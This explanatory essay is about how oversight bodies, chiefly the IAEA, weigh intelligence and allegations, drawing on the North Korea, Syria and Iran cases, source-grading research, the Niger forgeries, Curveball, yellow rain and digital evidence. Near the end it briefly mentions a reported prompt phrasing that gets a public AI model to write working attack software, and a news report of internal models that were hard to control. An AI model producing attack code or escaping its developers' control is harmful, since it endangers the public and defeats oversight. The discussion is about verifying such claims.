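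Under the protocol, when an outside report contradicts a state's declaration, the agency must put the inconsistency to the state and give it a chance to explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even if the agency asks for access first, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. Inspectors can ask to take samples at any place they name, but a state that cannot let them in may try to satisfy the request at a neighbouring place or by other means.

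Joining the protocol is voluntary, and a government with something to hide has little reason to do it. By August 2020, 145 states without nuclear weapons had signed the protocol or brought it into force. North Korea never did, Syria had not done so when the agency investigated the country, and Iran applied the protocol only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

### Looking at a whole country

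The IAEA used to plan its work building by building. Hibbs and colleagues list the four numbers it used: the quantity of material that mattered (8 kilograms for plutonium), how quickly inspectors had to notice a loss, the probability of noticing it, and the probability of a false alarm. Inspectors can estimate such probabilities for a store with a known number of drums, but they have no comparable way to estimate the chance of noticing a factory that isn't on any list.

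The state-level concept, a term the IAEA has used since 2004, starts with the country instead. The agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines it as considering a state's nuclear activities and capabilities "as a whole", within the scope of its safeguards agreement. Analysts identify the technically feasible routes the country could take to obtain material for a bomb, then decide what inspectors would need to detect along each one.

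Hibbs and colleagues give the example of a country with a declared uranium plant and a declared research reactor. The government could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract plutonium from them in a secret laboratory. Ordinary inspections could catch the diversion of uranium and the misuse of the reactor. To find the workshop and the laboratory, the agency might read the country's scientific papers, take samples at its research institutes and, where the Additional Protocol applies, ask to visit other places.

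This kind of analysis helps the agency judge an isolated tip. Suppose someone reports that a university has bought thick lead-glass windows, which protect workers from radiation. In a country without a reactor, the windows are probably for a hospital or physics department. In the country with the uranium plant and reactor, they might be for the missing laboratory, so the agency should at least ask about them.

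The agency adjusts its plan for each country according to six factors: the type of agreement and the agency's conclusions so far, the country's nuclear industry, the quality of its own system for accounting for nuclear material, the measures the agency can use there, the country's cooperation, and the agency's past experience. The factors do not include a judgment about whether the government wants a bomb. A team assigned to the country, called a state evaluation group, weighs inspection results together with satellite images, publications and information from other governments. A department director and an internal committee review the group's conclusions, and the director general reports to the board each year.

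For 2018, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 70 of the 174 countries where it applied comprehensive agreements. For most of the rest, it could conclude this only for declared material. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) recounts that Russia has called the concept "intelligence-driven", but the concept gives inspectors no additional legal rights.

### From a tip to a vote

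Suppose a government tells the IAEA that a neighbouring country once secretly kept uranium in a rented warehouse, and provides a photograph. The agency's staff first try to authenticate the photograph. Hibbs notes that governments make this harder by degrading such pictures before sharing them. The staff then check whether the neighbour declared the warehouse, whether older commercial satellite images show guards or unusual traffic, and whether trade records show relevant purchases. Even if all these checks support the report, the claim that the warehouse held uranium still comes from one source.

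The agency then writes to the accused state. The answer may settle the matter, for instance if the warehouse held hospital equipment and the owner can produce the invoices. If the answer is vague or contradicts other evidence, the agency asks to visit.

At a site, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory can find uranium particles on the cloths that are a few thousandths of a millimetre across and determine whether the uranium is natural, enriched or depleted. It can also tell whether people have processed the uranium (the agency calls such uranium "anthropogenic"). Cleaning and repainting often leave some particles behind. But the laboratory can learn little from a particle about how much material was once there or who brought it, so the agency has to take the results back to the state and ask for an explanation.

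The director general eventually reports to the board on what the agency asked, what it found and what the state refused. The board tries to decide by consensus, but a simple majority can find a state in non-compliance. If the board reports the state to the Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto action there.

The working rule behind this sequence is that intelligence may start an inquiry but should not by itself support a finding. No safeguards agreement spells this out. The photograph of the warehouse could justify a letter and a request to visit, but a finding would need the samples, the records or the state's own answers.

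### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had once, in 1990, separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. Inspectors took samples in the laboratory where it had done this.

Reactor plutonium contains an isotope that slowly decays into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so its quantity shows how long ago somebody purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match the waste it had supposedly come from. The agency therefore had its own evidence that the declaration was wrong, although American laboratories did part of the analysis. It could not tell whether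 North Korea had grams or kilograms of undeclared plutonium.

Analysing more of the waste might have answered that question, and American satellite images suggested where to find it. They showed that workers had covered one suspected waste site with earth and planted trees on it. They also showed a building near the separation laboratory whose lower storey had been buried. Inspectors who visited this building in 1992 saw only the floor above ground, and their hosts denied that there was a basement.

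On 9 February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no nuclear role. Later that month, agency staff showed the board the satellite images in a closed meeting, and the board called for access within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, and said the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

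The agency followed the working rule closely here. It learned the location of the two sites from intelligence, and American analysts thought that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The inspectors confirmed only that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, which was enough to justify the request for access. North Korea's declaration would still have been false even if the Americans had misread their pictures and the buried rooms had been empty.

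North Korea refused to let the inspectors into the two sites even though their evidence was well founded. According to Crail, the refusal set off an international crisis that ended a year later in a nuclear freeze agreement with the United States. The agreement postponed the inspection of the sites, and it collapsed before they were inspected. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

### Syria's building at Dair Alzour

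On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates, at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008. According to the information the agency received, the building was an unfinished reactor, built with North Korean help and not designed to produce electricity, and three other sites were linked to it. By April 2008 Syria had removed equipment from the ruins and buried the rest. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) expresses regret that the information came late and that Israel used force before the agency had a chance to establish the facts.

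Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. Syrian officials said that the building had been for missiles and that the area lacked the electricity, treated water and skilled people for a reactor. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this unlikely given the particles' form and distribution. Syria then refused further visits to Dair Alzour and any visit to the three other places, arguing that its agreement did not oblige it to open military sites. The agency replied that the agreement did not exempt military sites.

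The agency therefore had to assess a building that no longer existed, with evidence of very different origins.

| Evidence | Where it came from | What the IAEA made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of a reactor vessel | A member state | Compatible with its own estimate of the structure's dimensions |
| Images of the ruins | Two member states | Showed features a reactor would need, such as a shield and a spent fuel pond; a radar image that the agency obtained itself was consistent with them |
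| Size of the building | Commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007 | Comparable to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon |
| Pumps and pipes | Satellite images and the inspectors' visit | Enough to cool a 25-megawatt reactor |
| Uranium particles | The inspectors' samples | A connection to nuclear activities, with the origin unresolved |

These items differed in strength as well as origin. The samples also contained stainless steel of a type compatible with nuclear use, but ordinary industry uses such steel too, so its likelihood ratio cannot have been much above 1. The pumps were stronger evidence. Syria claimed that they supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away, but they had no connection to the plant until Syria laid a pipe to it after the bombing. A missile store also would not have needed so much river water.

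In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It explained in a footnote that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible, so it must draw reasonable inferences from all available information. The agency declined to assess the three other places because it did not know enough about them. It therefore accepted one part of the allegation and left another open, even though it had no particular reason to think the source was less reliable about the second part.

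On 9 June the board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The resolution (IAEA, 2011) cites both the conclusion about the reactor and Syria's refusal to discuss the site. Several abstainers thought "very likely" was too weak a basis for a referral and were uneasy about the agency's use of other countries' intelligence. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, reports that the agency's technical experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten peace. Russia and China had both voted against the resolution, so the Council was unlikely to act.

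Yukiya Amano, then director general, could have requested a special inspection but did not, although Olli Heinonen, who had led the agency's investigation in Syria until August 2010, had urged him to. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Heinonen (2010) warned that the agency's reluctance to use this power was damaging its authority. Another former head of safeguards, Bruno Pellaud, told Crail that a Syrian refusal would have given the referral much more substance. North Korea's reaction in 1993 was an obvious reason for caution, and there was little left to see at the bombed site. But the three other sites were still standing, and Heinonen's case looks strong given what inspectors later found there.

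Inspectors took samples at three places in Syria in 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, and found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). They learned of a further site containing nuclear material only after Assad fell that December. The new authorities promised unrestricted access in June 2025 and told the agency about the site in July 2026. American officials with access to good intelligence told the news site Axios that the material was yellowcake, a refined uranium ore, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). Weeks later, inspectors instead found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were in fuel rods, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* (2026).

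Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. According to the Associated Press' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad*, the agency now concluded that one of the three related sites had been for processing uranium or making fuel. The other two had stored construction material, and one of them was also intended for extracting plutonium. Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, described the reactor's design as very efficient for producing weapons material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

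On 9 September 2026 the board closed the case by consensus. In its report, the agency still called it "very likely" that the building had been a reactor, according to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*.

The agency only narrowly met the working rule in 2011. It had its own evidence of uranium, pumps and a building of the right size. But most of what it knew about the building's interior, which is what distinguishes a reactor from other large buildings with an ample water supply, came from other governments. Without their pictures, it probably could not have reached "very likely". The excavations show that the conclusion was correct, but not that the same method would have exposed a careful forgery.

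### Iran: documents before samples

The agency had already referred Iran to the Security Council once before it dealt with its most contentious intelligence. According to MyJoyOnline, the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The finding concerned years of undeclared nuclear work, much of which Iran had admitted after an exile group publicised two secret sites in 2002 and inspectors began asking questions.

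In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that reportedly came from a laptop taken out of Iran. They described a uranium processing project, tests of high explosives and a redesigned missile nose cone that could hold a nuclear warhead. The agency called these the "alleged studies". Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries, though it accepted that some of the names and events in them were real and said that its work on detonators had ordinary uses. In 2008 the agency reported that it had seen some of the documents but had not been allowed to keep copies, so it could not give them to Iran even though it was asking Iran to respond to them.

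By November 2011 the agency had more than a thousand pages of this material and information from over ten member states. It had also interviewed people involved, studied purchases and satellite images, and used information from Iran. Amano set out the case in an annex to his regular report. The agency found the information "overall, credible", and wrote that it indicated Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear explosive. According to the annex, Iran had run a structured programme until the end of 2003, and some activities might have continued.

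"Overall, credible" is a judgment about the information as a whole, so some documents could have been false and inspectors might not have confirmed every event. But many readers would have taken it as a verdict, and the agency could not easily withdraw it once it was public. Hibbs calls the publication a calculated risk. He contrasts it with the 2003 decision by Amano's predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, to reject intelligence about a revived Iraqi programme. That year the agency also exposed forged documents about uranium from Niger. Hibbs thinks the agency's credibility in such cases ultimately depends on the director general.

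The agency had used intelligence to support a public accusation, and the board expressed deep concern that month but did not make a new legal finding of non-compliance. This technically followed the working rule, but the accusation itself did much of the damage to Iran.

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers included a timetable for finishing the inquiry. Member states had said that Iran installed a chamber for explosive tests at Parchin, a military base. Iranian staff took samples there while the agency monitored them. Laboratories found two particles of what appeared to be processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material at the site. Years of building work had also seriously undermined the agency's ability to check the site.

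That December, the agency concluded in its final assessment that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a bomb before the end of 2003, and had continued some activities afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills, and it had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The board closed the matter on 15 December, which allowed the deal to go ahead. Some of the agency's questions were still unanswered, so the decision was as much political as technical.

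### The second warehouse

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took an archive of tens of thousands of pages on Iran's past weapons work. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented it in April and shared material with the IAEA. In September he told the UN General Assembly about a different warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, which he said had held nuclear equipment and material, and urged Amano to send inspectors immediately. Amano replied that the agency did not take any information at face value and visited places only when it needed to.

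Samples that inspectors took at Turquzabad in February 2019 contained particles of processed natural uranium, although Iran had declared no nuclear material there. Netanyahu's speech had been an uncorroborated report from a government hostile to Iran. The samples corroborated its central claim, that something nuclear had been there, but could not confirm his figure of 15 kilograms of radioactive material.

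The agency also wanted to visit other places, partly because of information from the archive. Iran refused access to two of them in early 2020, arguing that it did not have to answer allegations based on such sources. The board called for cooperation in June, and Iran let the inspectors in that August and September. They found processed uranium at both places. Iran later suggested that sabotage might explain the particles at Turquzabad, but it gave no evidence. Ynetnews reports that the agency complained it had not received "technically credible answers" about the material.

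In May 2025 the agency concluded that three places had belonged to an undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Turquzabad had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from it until 2018. The board voted on 12 June, with 19 in favour, 3 against and 11 abstaining. It found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at multiple places constituted non-compliance (IAEA, 2026). The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Grossi said the evidence broadly fitted the long-standing view that Iran had halted its coordinated weapons programme in 2003.

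This decision followed the working rule much more clearly than the 2011 annex had. The agency used intelligence to decide where to look, but it found the uranium in its own samples and based its judgment of Iran's explanations on six years of correspondence and meetings.

### After the attacks

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the vote, and the United States joined on 22 June. The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and left Iran at the end of the month. The agency had followed its procedure, but that procedure does not bind the governments that supply intelligence. Such governments had also used force in Syria before the agency could investigate there.

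Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025. In September it agreed with Grossi in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but it declared that agreement void on 20 November, the day the board adopted another resolution, according to the text of an agency report published by the Iranian news outlet Tabnak (*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). Before a second war began on 28 February 2026, inspectors had nevertheless visited the facilities that the 2025 strikes had missed.

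The agency's statute requires the board to report its finding to the Security Council, but the board had meanwhile put this off. According to the UK government (2026), members wanted to give Iran time to change course. They deferred the report in June and September 2025 and passed up another opportunity that November. On 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case, the board sent Iran's case to the Council. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that 23 members voted in favour, 8 abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The resolution also backed a diplomatic settlement, but Tehran rejected the resolution as political and unlawful, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

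By 13 November, the only Iranian facility inspectors had seen since the second war began was the Bushehr power plant. Before the 2025 attacks, the agency had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the usual level for weapons. It no longer knows what has happened to this stock. In its latest report, summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency says it cannot rule out that declared material has been diverted. Tabnak correctly points out that this does not prove diversion.

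Russia blames the attackers for the loss of access. Ulyanov (2026), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, argued in June that before the bombing, inspectors had all the access they needed at declared Iranian facilities and had found no sign of diversion there. This is a fair objection to treating the missing stock as evidence of a violation, but it does not apply to the 2025 finding, which concerned places Iran had never declared.

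### What a refusal proves

In all three countries, the board relied partly on the government's refusal to open a site or explain what inspectors had found. A refusal is evidence for the original allegation only if a guilty state is more likely to refuse than an innocent one. The difference may be small, because innocent states also have military secrets, and some would refuse on principle to answer an enemy's accusations.

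Suppose that 90% of guilty states and 30% of innocent ones would refuse a particular visit, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the agency thought there was a 17% chance that the allegation was true, a refusal would raise that to about 38%, so the allegation would still probably be false. Uranium particles at an undeclared site would usually be much stronger evidence, because an innocent state would rarely have them there.

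The board can still act on a refusal, because a state that has promised access breaks its promise by withholding it, whether or not it has a secret programme. But the board should find only that the state failed to cooperate and leave the truth of the allegation open. If the board treated a refusal as proof, a hostile government could get a rival condemned by making allegations about its most sensitive military bases and waiting for it to refuse access. The Additional Protocol reduces this danger by requiring the agency to ask for an explanation first.

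The distinction has become more important since the attacks on Iran. A government that fears another air raid has a reason to hide its enriched uranium even if it has no plan to build a bomb. Iran's refusal to reveal where the material is remains a serious problem for inspectors, but it is weaker evidence that Iran plans to build a bomb than the same refusal would have been before the attacks.

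## Testing whether a report is authentic

When a government gives the IAEA a photograph of a suspicious warehouse, the agency's staff try to authenticate it before they write to the accused state. A photograph or document is authentic if it comes from the time, place and author it appears to come from. An authentic item can still mislead. According to *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons*, a list on a campaign website, George Bush and Tony Blair pointed in September 2002 to commercial satellite photographs of new buildings at a former Iraqi nuclear site, and Blair said they showed that the threat was real. The photographs were authentic, but in March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no indication of "resumed nuclear activities" in buildings that were new or rebuilt since 1998, as Britain's official Iraq Inquiry records.

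A forged document can describe something that really happened, so analysts have to judge the source and the story separately, as a widely used grading system requires.

### Grading the source and the story

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An analyst gives each raw report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the information.

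| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's past record, and the number depends mainly on how well the report fits what the analyst already knows. If an engineer with a long record of accurate reports passes on an implausible rumour, the report might get a B5. A stranger's tip that matches customs records might get an F2. Most AI whistleblowers would start at F because few people report an employer more than once, so most have no past record to judge.

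In practice, analysts rarely assign the two grades independently. During an American army exercise in the 1960s, B2 alone made up 74% of all the grades, and the six matching pairs from A1 to F6 made up 87%. B2 is a comfortable choice because it suggests that a report is useful without committing the analyst to much.

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes that exercise and reports a test of how people read the grades. Thirty-seven US Army captains, all near the end of an intelligence course, did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they read two reports, each warning of an attack on a different camp, and judged which camp the enemy was more likely to attack. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. In the first session, the captains chose the camp in the report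 with the better number 72% of the time.

In another task, they saw only one of a report's two grades and estimated the other. Ten of the 37 treated the grades as unrelated, as the army manual required. The other 27 assumed that a good source meant a credible story.

The captains then turned grades into probabilities. Each was fairly consistent from one session to the next, but they disagreed widely with each other. Some captains gave a report from a "fairly reliable" source a 40% chance of being true, and others gave it 80%. The range for "possibly true" was the same. An analyst could therefore write "possibly true" about a report he thought was probably false, and a colleague could read it as a strong warning. The sample was small, and Samet had dropped 12 other officers for incoherent answers, so the real disagreement may have been wider.

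The wording of a question also affects how analysts judge a report. In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts compared an improbable story from a completely reliable source (rated A5) with a confirmed story from an unreliable one (E1). They judged the confirmed story more likely to be accurate but the improbable one more trustworthy. An official who asks staff whether a tip is "trustworthy" may therefore get an answer about the person who sent it instead of whether the tip is accurate.

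Samet suggested replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true. This would end the confusion over words, and an oversight body needs such a number to compare with its action threshold. But the number alone doesn't show how the analyst reached it, so the file should also record what the source saw in person, how they learned the rest, and what they stand to gain.

The probability that a report is true depends on how likely the allegation was beforehand as well as on the source's record, though a good record is easily mistaken for that probability. Suppose a source has been right four times out of five on questions with two equally likely answers, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. If the source now makes an allegation that had a 1% chance of being true, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 4%, far below the source's 80% success rate.

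### Copies that look like confirmation

The code's highest credibility grade is for information that other sources confirm, so it matters whether those sources are independent. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, have a combined ratio of 25, which raises a prior of 1% to about 20%. If the second report only repeats the first, the ratio stays at 5 and the probability rises only to about 5%.

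Even a suspicion that one report copied another removes most of the second report's value. Suppose a newspaper would run a damaging story about 50% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones, a ratio of 5. A second newspaper has an even chance of copying the first and otherwise does its own reporting to the same standard. Once the first story is out, the second newspaper runs it about 75% of the time if the company is guilty and 55% of the time if it is innocent. The second story therefore has a ratio of about 1.4, and the two stories combined have a ratio of about 7.

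People are bad at making this correction. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one pessimistic article and four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert. A second group read the same set, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

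People who had read about four experts were 15 points more confident of improvement, on a 100-point scale, than the third group. Those who had read about one expert four times were 13 points more confident than the third group, and the two-point difference was not statistically significant. Readers could pick out the experts afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked the names.

The participants may have assumed that each of the four journalists had checked the expert's claims. Yousif and colleagues tested this by replacing the articles with essays by students, who could not have checked anything, and got much the same result. The participants were members of the public, and trained analysts may do better. But analysts often cannot see where a report came from. If two governments each send the IAEA a summary without naming the source, the agency may not be able to tell whether both relied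 on the same defector.

### The Niger papers

The case against Iraq in 2002 and 2003 included documents about a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. The claim had some plausibility, since Iraq had once run a large secret nuclear programme. But the IAEA had reported in 1997 that there were no indications that Iraq had kept any physical capability to make significant amounts of weapon-usable nuclear material (IAEA, 2003). A new purchase of uranium would have been an important sign that the programme was restarting.

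Baute, at the agency's Iraq office, asked the United States for its information on 6 January 2003. A week later the State Department's analyst for Iraq's nuclear programme told colleagues that the purchase agreement was probably a hoax. The agreement had come with a paper describing a joint military campaign by several countries, including both Iraq and Iran. The analyst thought this paper was clearly a forgery, and the two documents seemed to bear the same embassy stamps.

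The United States gave the agency the documents in February. According to VOA, inspectors obtained genuine correspondence from Niger's government and compared its format, contents and signatures with those of the papers. Sources told CNN (2003) that one letter had a "childlike" signature that was clearly not the president's. Another, dated October 2000, was on the paper of a 1980s military government and carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office many years earlier. A real letter would almost never contain such mistakes, so any one was enough to discredit the letter it appeared in.

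ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. Four days later the CIA accepted this in a memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), which adds that the United States had expressed concern about the documents when it handed them over. If so, the United States gave a warning in private that it left out of its public statements about African uranium.

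Blair later told Parliament that the inspectors had received information from "a number of sources". IAEA officials contradicted him in the newspaper Dawn, saying that the forged documents were the only intelligence they had at the time and that they had since heard only vague mention of more. Britain maintained that it had separate intelligence, which outsiders could not examine. Because the documents were forged, they gave nobody a reason to believe that Iraq had looked for uranium in Africa, though the forgery does not prove that it never did.

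### Curveball and the suspected sites

The allegation that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended on the account of an Iraqi chemical engineer, whom American officials code-named Curveball. He had sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on laboratories mounted on trucks. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports but did not let American intelligence officers question him before the war. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the story to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

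Powell cited four human sources, which sounded like strong corroboration. In 2005, the official US commission on the intelligence failure found that virtually all the information on the mobile laboratories had come from one of them, Curveball. Another was a defector whom the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already labelled a fabricator, but the warning never reached the people who prepared the speech.

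Some of Curveball's story was easy to check. He said the trucks drove in and out of a building at a site near Baghdad, but UN inspectors who went there a few days after Powell's speech found a wall in the way. Satellite images had already shown the wall, but some analysts thought it was temporary or that Iraq had put it there to deceive them. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

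Intelligence about particular sites was little more reliable. Hans Blix, who had headed the IAEA during the North Korean crisis, by then led the UN inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. He said in June 2003 that his teams had visited a great many sites suggested by intelligence services, found something at only three, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any. Nuclear inspectors did find documents on laser enrichment at a former scientist's home, but the work dated from before 1991.

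A few dozen empty sites show that the people who chose them knew less than they thought. That should have lowered confidence in their remaining claims, even though empty sites do not prove that a country has no weapons.

### Yellow rain

Laboratory results can be as misleading as photographs and defectors. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia of using trichothecenes, poisons that fungi make naturally. American reports listed about 400 attacks. Many of the witnesses were Hmong, members of a highland people who had fought alongside the CIA in Laos and then fled to camps in Thailand. They described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft like rain, and some brought leaves and bark with yellow spots.

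EBSCO's *Yellow Rain Hearing* lists four kinds of evidence for the accusation: interviews, the spotted samples, laboratory reports of toxins, and secret intelligence that independent scientists could not examine. By July 1982 the journal *Science* was calling the American case "persuasive". According to Wikipedia's *Yellow rain*, the UN sent experts who interviewed refugees but could not enter Laos or Cambodia, and their first investigation was inconclusive.

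The most detailed critique is *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008). Both were parties to the dispute, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, did some of the fieldwork. But much of their account comes from declassified American telegrams, and government laboratories in several countries confirmed its central findings.

In January 1982 a British government scientist examined one of the samples under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined a hundred or more samples, and all of them were mostly pollen. American officials replied that the attackers must have added pollen to help the poison stay in people's lungs, and one official called it a "clever mixture". They treated a finding that counted against the charge as further evidence for it, much as some analysts later did with the wall in Iraq.

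Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia, and that no two spots had the same mix, even on a single leaf. A Soviet factory was unlikely to have produced such variety. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied Asian honeybees, recognised the description as bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched a swarm in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes. The bees flew too high to see easily. Chinese scientists had also attributed a similar panic in 1976 to bee droppings, but Western investigators did not hear of their article until 1983.

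The interviews had serious faults too. In 1979 a US Army team let its interpreters select only refugees who said they had seen an attack, so the team never heard from people who had been nearby and noticed nothing. Its questionnaire began by asking about people's health before "this incident". A joint State and Defense Department team that arrived in Thailand in 1983 was much more careful. It interviewed people again and questioned their neighbours. One man who had described attacks he saw "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about them from others. Three families whose houses had stood ten metres apart disagreed by more than four months about the date of an attack.

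The remaining evidence was the toxins, which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from supposed victims. But according to a later military report, the same laboratory found these toxins, called trichothecenes, in samples from 24 of 146 people who had not been attacked, or about 16%. Taken at face value, these figures give a positive result a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. That probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because experiments on monkeys suggested that the traces disappear from blood within hours, and the refugees had walked for weeks before anyone took samples. The Minnesota laboratory had also worked with large amounts of the same toxins, so its equipment may have contaminated the samples. A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples.

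The joint team told Washington in November 1985 that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The US government did not publish this finding or withdraw its accusation. The bee explanation accounts for the yellow spots, which had been the most solid evidence of an attack, but it cannot account for every illness or death among people who were under bombardment, and many Hmong still reject it. Meselson and Robinson recommend cross-checking witnesses, having a second laboratory repeat every important test, and letting outside critics examine the theory, which is the hardest of the three for a body that relies on secret intelligence.

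### Checking digital evidence

Much of the evidence that reaches an oversight body is digital. The Berkeley Protocol, published in 2020 by the University of California, Berkeley and the UN human rights office, sets standards for handling such evidence. Lawyers and human rights investigators wrote it with courts in mind, but most of its methods would suit a regulator.

Suppose someone posts a video of a warehouse full of advanced AI chips that the owner should not have. Investigators first save the video, the web page and its address, and compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They then log everyone who handles the file. This record, called the chain of custody, shows that the video in the final report is the one they collected, but not what happened to it before they found it.

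The investigators then look into the account that posted the video and search for earlier copies, because many misleading videos are real footage of some other event. To find the location, they compare the doors, signs and skyline with maps and satellite images. Shadows and weather may reveal the time. The file's metadata, such as the date and the type of camera, can help, but many websites remove it and anyone can edit it. If everything fits, the investigators know where and when somebody filmed the warehouse, but they may still not know whether the boxes contain the chips.

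AI makes forgery much easier. In June 2025, the fact-checking team BBC Verify found dozens of fake or misleading videos about the war between Israel and Iran, some of them made with AI. The three most popular fakes together had more than 100 million views. That October, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, prompted OpenAI's video generator Sora to illustrate 20 false claims, and it produced convincing videos for 16 of them.

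These fakes also lower the value of genuine evidence. In the earlier example with a likelihood ratio of 20, only 2% of innocent companies drew a report. If easily made forgeries raise that figure to 20%, the ratio falls to 2, even though the honest reports are as accurate as before. Fakes also make people more likely to believe a guilty party who dismisses an authentic video as AI-generated.

A forger with a chatbot would be unlikely to name the wrong foreign minister, so internal mistakes like those that exposed the Niger papers will become rarer. Comparing a document with records someone else holds still works, because the forger cannot change those. Some cameras and editing programs now attach a digitally signed history to a file. A valid signature is useful evidence of where the file came from, but a missing one is weak evidence of forgery while most genuine files have none.

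### Testing claims about AI models

If a report accuses an AI company, the best way to check it may be to test the company's model. Suppose a researcher reports that a model sold to the public will write working attack software when a user phrases the request in a certain way. A transcript proves little, since anyone can fake one, but a regulator can give the same request to the same version of the model and check the output. The regulator doesn't need to know anything about the researcher's character or motives to do this.

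The test can confirm a report more easily than refute it, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the model misbehaves in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 37% chance of missing the problem, and about 300 are needed to reduce that chance to 5%. The company may also have changed the model since the report, so the researcher should record the version, settings and exact wording, and the regulator should test quickly. Even after a successful repetition, the danger remains uncertain until someone competent has checked that the software works and that older tools could not have produced it as easily.

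Outsiders cannot run a model that exists only inside a laboratory. For a claim like the one Axios reported in November 2026, about internal models that were hard to control, the evidence is staff accounts, test results and computer logs, and the company holds nearly all the records. The investigator is in much the same position as the joint team in Thailand and can likewise interview people separately, ask what each one saw, and look for colleagues who were present and disagree.

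An employee who is afraid to hand over a confidential test report could give the regulator its hash instead. If the regulator later obtains the report through a formal request, a matching hash shows that the company has supplied the same file the employee had. A mismatch would prove less, because saving the file again in another format also changes its hash.

### Accusations of copying and smuggling

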